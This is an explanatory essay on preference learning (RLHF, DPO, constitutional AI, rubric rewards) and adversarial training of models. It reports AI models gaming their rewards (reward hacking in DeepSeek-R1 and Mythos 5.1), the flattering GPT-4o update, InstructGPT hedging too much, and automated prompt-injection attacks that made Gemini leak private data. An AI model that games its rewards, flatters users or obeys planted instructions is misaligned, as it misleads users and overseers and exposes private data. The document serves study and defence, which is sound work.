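### The penalty for drifting away

Reinforcement learning will exploit any output that the reward model overrates, including nonsense. Ziegler's group therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward of each output $y$ to a prompt $x$:

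$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a given text, the reward for that text falls by $2.3\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

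The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reward reweights the starting model's probabilities. With $\beta = 0.5$, each extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability relative to other texts by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Text that the starting model would almost never write becomes common only if its reward is very high.

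The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge. In the style tasks, where the labellers judged only style, it also preserved grammar and relevance. Without it, the model trained for cheerfulness produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". The 2017 agents were trained without such a penalty and didn't need one, because they started out moving at random and had no earlier skills to preserve. Ziegler's group added it when they applied the method to language models, taking the idea from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue.

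### Better labels and over-optimisation

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, from the same OpenAI team, returned to summaries of Reddit posts. They went back to comparing pairs and collected 64,832 comparisons. They collected these in large batches, retraining the models in between, rather than continuously, which had made it hard for Ziegler's group to check the labels. They trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

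People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to the original human ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion weights, length accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation, and after correcting for it people still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without having trained on any. The paper lacks an important comparison with imitation alone when the same money is spent on high-quality written examples.

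The experiments also measured what happens when training optimizes a policy too strongly against a fixed reward model. The researchers trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, but then people's ratings fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually higher predicted rewards went with worse summaries. The agent that rallied endlessly at Pong had shown the same weakness, so this finding about reward models carried over to language models.

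### Following instructions

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything that customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion weights. They first trained the model to imitate labellers' answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model they used 33,000 prompts, each with between four and nine answers for a labeller to rank. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the loss averages over all the pairs from one prompt:

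$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function of the reward gap. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, so they kept each prompt's pairs together. They then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, with the KL penalty.

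Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent. New labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had much the same preferences as the original ones.

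The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Labellers had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, so the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. It also hedged too much, and the authors suspected that labellers had been rewarding caution.

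Training on preferences also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning reduced this loss, called an "alignment tax", and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

The link between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT is unusually clear. Ouyang and colleagues call their work a direct application of RLHF and cite the 2017 paper for the method, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, also co-wrote that paper. They also describe it as a technique for systems that customers already use. A developer has therefore stated that it uses the method, though in altered form. The 2017 way of checking results did not carry over, because a request for a short story has no hidden true reward to score the answer against. Ziegler's group had still run such a check,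 using a sentiment classifier in place of the human, but Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured which outputs labellers preferred.

### What pretraining saved

The Atari agents started with random weights and had to learn everything about the goal from human choices. A pretrained language model can already write grammatical text on most subjects, so the choices only have to shift it towards one kind of text. The reward model also begins as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it can interpret text from the start. Pretraining is probably why 5,000 choices were enough to change GPT-2's style.

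Pretraining also helped the model generalize from the labels. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little of it involved code, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. Imitation and reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

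Training a model to play an Atari game from human comparisons took about five hours of people's time, worth some $36 at the American minimum wage. The summarization dataset took thousands of hours, plus a good deal of the researchers' own time, and Stiennon's group also needed about 320 GPU-days to train its 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. But the cost fell relative to what the model could do afterwards, since one set of rankings now improved its answers to a very wide range of requests.

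## Preference learning in current model training

Anthropic and Google state that they still train their models on preference data. OpenAI describes something similar, though none of the three fully explains its procedure. The 2017 method had four parts: a choice between two outputs, a person who makes the choice, a reward model fitted to many such choices, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. For each part, at least one developer now uses an alternative.

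### What developers disclose

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the model's post-training techniques. The training section of the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names neither, and mentions only post-training towards the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic may still use preference learning, however, because both cards also describe crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out between the two cards, also lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, for both images and text. It doesn't state whether people or other models expressed the preferences.

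Google is more specific about the source. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "human-preference data" in post-training, alongside reinforcement learning that can draw on reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) uses the same phrase for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither document explains whether Google fits a reward model to this data or uses it another way. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks the company's methods of acquiring data as undisclosed, partly because Google introduces its list with "for example", so the list may be incomplete.

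OpenAI's clearest description of how it trains models after pretraining is in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company fine-tunes on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with rewards from many sources. The rewards reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions ChatGPT conversations, synthetic data and work by hired professionals, but not preference data. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI used none, because the summary follows a European form that mostly covers where data came from, not what the developer did with it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*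 (2025) describes the form as a minimal baseline.

Developers of open-weight models publish more about their algorithms, but hardly more about their human data. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a 2026 chapter of his book, that no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI. Smaller teams avoid human data partly because of its cost. A small contract with a data vendor lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and the team has to expect to discard some early batches.

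### Dropping the separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons directly, with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from the best policy under a reward with a KL penalty, writing $Z(x)$ for the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one:

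$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the usual loss, with $\pi$ as the model in training, gives

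$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The model's own probabilities now serve as the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 73 per cent requires the two logarithms to differ by 10. The odds between the two answers have then shifted by a factor of about 22,000, or roughly 5 per cent per token over an answer of 200 tokens.

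DPO therefore keeps the comparison formula and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It has two known weaknesses. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so training can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so people don't judge new outputs from the policy as it improves. Leaving out this step had already hurt the Pong agent in 2017. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the current model or a close relative, and teams that use DPO often collect comparisons in several rounds for this reason.

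In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with DPO on human comparisons, and kept a reward model to select answers for the models to imitate. The non-profit institute Ai2 used DPO for Olmo 3 in 2025 with much less judging. Many of Olmo's pairs simply rank an answer from a 32-billion-weight model above one from a 0.6-billion-weight model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers.

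### Comparisons made by a model

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic kept the reward model but replaced many of the human labellers with a language model. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned it on the revisions. Then they showed a model two answers to a prompt, together with one of 16 written principles, and asked which answer followed the principle better. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label for training the reward model.

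The 2017 loss can use the judging model's probabilities without any new mathematics, because the label $\mu$, which used to be 0, ½ or 1, can take any value from 0 to 1. When the judging model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced extreme answers. Bai's group therefore restricted those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

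People were still involved. They wrote the principles, and the reward model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, alongside 183,000 machine-made ones for harmlessness. But human judgement now entered the process at a different point. A labeller for InstructGPT ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, whereas someone writing a principle affects every pair that the principle helps to decide. People can also inspect a written principle, unlike the combined tastes of 40 contractors. But the judging model has to interpret the principle, and can repeat the same misreading many thousands of times.

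### Rewards from checkers and rubrics

A checker is a program that determines whether an answer is right. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. The result sets the reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the reward does not have to be learned from human choices.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The only rewards were for correct answers and for following a set format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. The training algorithm generates a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If 4 of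 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

R1-Zero's training can hardly be called a descendant of preference learning. Christiano's group wanted to train agents without programmed rewards, and their comparison agents, which trained directly on the Atari game score, are closer precedents for R1-Zero. Some methods combine the two approaches. Lambert describes preference pairs in which the chosen answer passed a check and the rejected answer failed, so a developer can keep the comparison loss and use software to label the pairs.

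Rubrics extend the idea to answers that no program can check. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights, and a language model decides which of them an answer meets. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, a simple reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for plain language. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't ask about other medicines gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7. Someone still has to decide that urgent care matters two and a half times as much as plain language, and comparisons were meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

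Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, combined rubrics with comparisons in *Kimi K2* (2025). For tasks such as creative writing, the model ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria guard against the model's known weaknesses as a judge, for instance by forbidding answers that open with a compliment to the user or explain why they are good. Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may still favour confident answers where doubt would be more appropriate.

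### Optimising against an imperfect reward

All of these rewards are proxies for what the developer wants, and a policy optimised hard enough against a proxy will produce outputs where the two differ. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this with summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, measured it more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

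They measured distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the small model scores highest. For that method, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors erode that gain. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the first curve peaks at $d=2.5$ with a score of 1.25, and at $d=5$ the policy is no better than when it started. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance.

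The gold judge was itself a network, so the exact curves show how one model diverges from another, not how people's opinions would have changed. But the general pattern has held up in later, much larger models. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against the preference-based reward led to reward hacking.

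Automated checkers can also reward a model for the wrong things, because they test only for what their designers defined as success. Anthropic found that some computer-use environments used to train Mythos 5.1 had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out from training. It audited every environment in that mix and removed the faulty ones from future runs. Anthropic also found that in most long programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about how a grader would score it even though the prompt mentioned no grader. The rate stayed fairly constant afterwards. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these episodes, and it reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

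### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On 27 April the company responded by changing the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

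A useful reward signal can lead a model to favour flattery if the signal is weighted too heavily. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.66. At 50 per cent the two tie, and above that the flattering answer scores higher, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

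Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also differ from the older method in two ways. First, each applies to a single answer, and Christiano's group had found scores less consistent than comparisons. Second, the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether people should label answers to their own prompts at all, because of sycophancy. With ratings from ordinary users, the prompt writer and the rater can't be separated. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, said in a post quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

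The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's trials with a small group of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they checked the model with the kind of signal that had helped to distort it. Ziegler's group had called this practice perilous in 2019. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and relied on the trial results instead. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed. The company called it an early assessment and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

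### Whether checkable rewards are displacing preferences

Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT appeared, many companies doubted that they needed RLHF and repeated that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment". He thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early did better.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human judgement limits what a system can learn, because the system can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from measured consequences instead. R1-Zero's results support this view, since it became good at competition mathematics without people rating its solutions.

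Many requests have no answer that software can check. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. Software can check the letters, but a policy rewarded only for those could earn the full reward with four dull sentences. A letter of condolence lacks even a simple feature like that to check. Of the customer requests that Ouyang's group collected for InstructGPT, about 46 per cent asked for text generation and another 11 per cent for brainstorming. Programming surely makes up a larger share now, but people still make these other requests.

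DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, and for the version meant for general use the company brought back reward models trained on preferences. DeepSeek's earlier model V3, rather than human labellers, had made the comparisons for helpfulness.

Rubrics may well come to cover whatever checkers can't, which would remove much of the remaining need for human comparisons. But this would not fully displace preference learning. Kimi K2 applied its rubric by comparing answers in pairs, and a model's judgement that a poem is vivid is a learned preference whether or not the criterion is written down. Even Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust which measured consequences count as success.

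Checkable rewards have probably taken over from human comparisons as the main source of improvement in mathematics and programming, where those comparisons were never especially good. In other areas, human preferences are still used alongside checkable rewards. This is hard to confirm because no frontier developer publishes the share of training that each kind of reward receives.

### What is left of the 2017 method

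Developers still face the same problem of training models towards goals that people recognise but can't write down, and OpenAI's list of reward signals is largely an attempt to solve it.

Preference learning carried over in altered form. Its distinctive step, learning from choices between outputs, has the highest grade of evidence for Anthropic and Google, whose own documents mention preference data for released models. A model or a program, rather than a person, now often makes the choice. The separate reward model has become optional, and reinforcement learning also uses other rewards. There is no public evidence on whether developers of the closed models of 2026 still fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to human choices.

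The main finding, that policies exploit errors in a learned reward, carried over, and policies were found to exploit errors in checkers too. The finding that comparisons are steadier than scores has carried over less consistently. Lambert describes labelling forms with five or eight degrees of preference, but Anthropic's early work reduced these to a simple choice between answers before training. OpenAI's thumbs signal returned to rating one answer at a time.

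The practice of scoring an agent on a hidden true reward mostly did not carry over to frontier language models. Gao et al. imitated it in the laboratory by using a "gold" reward model in place of the true reward, but when OpenAI evaluated a GPT-4o update in April 2025, its nearest substitute was the opinion of a few testers that something felt off.

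## Adversarial training

By 2014, Szegedy's and Goodfellow's groups were already training networks on attacks found against those networks. Later researchers built on a 2017 version from a group at MIT, which formulated the idea as a single optimisation problem and paired it with a stronger attack. Google and OpenAI have since adapted the method to publicly used language models.

### The min–max objective

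Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all changes that move each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker picks the change in $S$ that raises the loss most, and the developer picks weights that keep this worst loss low on average. If the worst loss on an image is close to zero, no change in $S$ can make the network misclassify that image.

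Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the inner loop approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ resets any pixel that has passed its limit to that limit. The fast gradient sign method is a single step of this kind with $\alpha=\epsilon$. Several smaller steps usually produce a stronger attack, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

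The outer loop is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. Each update makes the old attacks out of date, so the inner loop finds new ones for the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring how the attack was found, because under certain conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

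A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates both loops. Suppose its score is $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$. The weights start at $(1, 1)$, the training example is $x=(1, 0.1)$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.2.

- Before the attack, the score is 1.1 and the loss is 0.29.
- Both weights are positive, so the attacker does most damage by lowering both inputs, which gives $(0.8, -0.1)$. The score falls to 0.7 and the loss rises to 0.40. The gradient's sign is the same everywhere in a linear model, so a single step of 0.2 finds the exact maximum.
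- The outer loop updates the weights on the attacked example. With a learning rate of 1, they become $(1.27, 0.97)$, and the worst-case loss falls to 0.34.

An ordinary training step on the original example would have given $(1.25, 1.02)$. The second input is weak evidence for the label. Ordinary training still puts a little more weight on it, while adversarial training puts less weight on it because the attacker can change that input's sign.

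### Results on images

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and used seven PGD steps per image in training. The resulting network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for a network of the same design with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. Results on MNIST were much better, at 98.8 per cent on unaltered digits and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack tried.

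These figures mean little if PGD approximates the maximum poorly. To check, the group ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. This was a bold inference from an experimental pattern, and they acknowledged that isolated, much worse inputs might exist.

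The strength of the attack used in the inner loop of training mattered a great deal. With large $\epsilon$, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD. Larger networks also coped better with training against PGD, while very small ones ended up giving every image the same label.

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as a normal one. The paper's best model trained on 300 million synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. It classified about 74 per cent of attacked images and about 94 per cent of unaltered ones correctly.

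That was a record in 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous best was 71 per cent. AutoAttack is slightly stronger than PGD, so the gain since 2017 is, if anything, a little larger than the raw difference in scores. Progress was still slow for seven years of work on such small images.

Bartoldson's group also trained many smaller models to predict how accuracy under attack would improve with more computing. They projected that it would level off near 90 per cent, and that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. In a small study, people also reached only about 90 per cent, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The set $S$ is meant to contain only changes that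 preserve the correct label, but even on this benchmark it includes some that don't.

### The trade-off with accuracy

The 2017 network lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues from the same MIT group argued that such a loss can be unavoidable, and they invented a classification task to prove it. One input agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. A large number $d$ of other inputs are very noisy, each with a mean of $\eta$ in the direction of the label and a variance of 1.

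Each noisy input barely predicts the label on its own, but their average predicts it more than 99 per cent of the time if $\eta \geq 3/\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ noisy inputs, $\eta$ can be as low as 0.03. An attacker who moves every input by $2\eta$, here 0.06, turns an average of $+0.03$ into $-0.03$, so the average now predicts the wrong label just as reliably. The attack can't change the sign of the first input, whose value is $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that input keeps its 95 per cent accuracy with or without the attack.

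The theorem generalises this. If a classifier is wrong on a share $\delta$ of ordinary examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the first input. With $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can't exceed 19 per cent under attack. More data doesn't help, since the conflict lies in the task itself.

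How closely real tasks resemble this one is an empirical question. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, presumably because it acted as data augmentation. As the dataset grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson's group reached 94 per cent accuracy on unaltered images with adversarial training, which shows that much of the original loss in accuracy was avoidable with enough data and computing.

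### What changes with text

Each part of the min–max formula is hard to apply to text. PGD can't take small steps between tokens, and a thorough search by swapping tokens requires running a very large model thousands of times for every training example.

The set $S$ is even harder to replace. A limit on the number of changed words would exclude many attacks that work and allow edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, such as adding "not". Someone who plants instructions in a web page can write as much as they like. Without a stated set, the maximum is taken over all possible text, and nobody can check whether a model's loss is low on all of it.

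The loss needs a replacement too, and prompt injection is easier to score than the harmfulness of an answer. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini models would leak private data. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called a particular software function with the private data in it. A yes-or-no result gives a search for attacks very little guidance, because a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. The group had to devise graded scores instead, and a language model acting as judge was poor at ranking failed attacks.

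Researchers have adapted the inner loop of adversarial training, which searches for attacks on the model, in two ways. Some search for changes to the model's internal representations, which are continuous, unlike text. Others still search over text but use another language model to do it.

### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's activations instead of its input. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective as

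$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\tilde H \in B(H_l(x;\theta),\,\epsilon)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y\big)\Big]$$

The model produces activations $H_l$ at layer $l$ from the text $x$. PGD then searches for replacement activations $\tilde H$, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real ones, that raise the loss most. The remaining layers process the replacements, and the outer loop trains the model to give the right output despite them. The first term preserves performance on unattacked text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the attacked case.

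Latent adversarial training predates its use on language models. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) cite a 2018 paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues for the technique. They wanted to protect against failures for which developers have no examples, including trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, the method could improve robustness to attacks not used in training. They also found cases where robustness training made a model more vulnerable to new failures.

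In a targeted version for chatbots, the inner loop searches for the shift in activations that makes a specific harmful answer most likely, and the outer loop trains the model to refuse under that shift. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this repeatedly trains the model against much the same harmful answer, whereas real jailbreaks produce varied outputs such as role-play, computer code and other languages. Their inner loop searches for several different shifts at once.

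A more basic concern is that there may be no text that could produce the activations in $B$, so the model may be learning to resist attacks that nobody can carry out while missing some that people can. $\epsilon$ also no longer has the meaning it had for images, because a person can confirm that an altered photograph still shows a horse but cannot check activations this way.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared latent adversarial training with other defences, including the paper's own, on four open models. Latent adversarial training gave the highest safety scores on three. On the fourth, the paper's method was about as safe and did much less harm to the model's usefulness, measured by knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. Latent adversarial training had about twice as much training data, so the comparison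 somewhat overstates its performance.

Working with activations takes less computation than searching through text, but the amount is still substantial. He's group estimates that eight PGD steps take up about two-thirds of the computation. The chatbot experiments by Chen's and Assogba's groups used open models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and He's group tested only classifiers, so these experiments applied the method outside frontier models. Shi's group mentions latent adversarial training as an alternative, but describes training Gemini on attacks written as text.

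### Gemini and automated red teaming

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In the automated form, a language model writes a candidate attack, the target model responds, and the attacker receives a score, revises its text and tries again. The search needs no gradients and can produce ordinary persuasive prose. It has no counterpart to Mądry's 100,000 restarts, so nobody knows how close it comes to the worst possible attack.

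Shi's group used this kind of search to prepare training data for Gemini 2.5. They generated a varied set of conversations in which a model uses tools, for example to read email, and has access to invented private information. They then ran several automated attacks, used the successful texts as examples for generating many thousands more, and planted these in what the tools returned. To get a good response to each attack, they added a warning to the prompt, which made the model much more likely to ignore the planted instructions, and kept only the responses that another classifier judged to be doing what the user had asked.

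Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on those responses without the warning. Using a Gemini model's own answers kept the examples close to its normal style, which reduced the risk of damaging other abilities. Google also used reinforcement learning for adversarial training, since this method needs no prepared answers.

The test required each attack to find a single text that would make the model reveal passport numbers across many unseen conversations. The email tool had appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool had not. The attacks could only query the target model, though in two cases they also had access to its output probabilities. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found.

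| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, in natural language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor and critic, in natural language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47 per cent, which is in percentage points, since the six attack success rates average 89 per cent for the older model and 42 per cent for the newer one. Random tokens, the least natural kind of attack, almost stopped working. Tree search still succeeded more than half the time on email and nearly always on the calendar. Even after the training, it found its best calendar text in 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

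Averaging over attacks overstates how well a defence would hold up against a real opponent, who will use whichever attack works best. The min–max objective takes the maximum over attacks for this reason. Measured against the most effective attack, the calendar result improved by 5.4 points.

The comparison is also between two generations of Gemini, which differ in many ways besides this training. Shi's group thinks that the newer model's greater ability partly explains why attacks in natural language remained effective. In their experience, models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the instructions an attacker plants.

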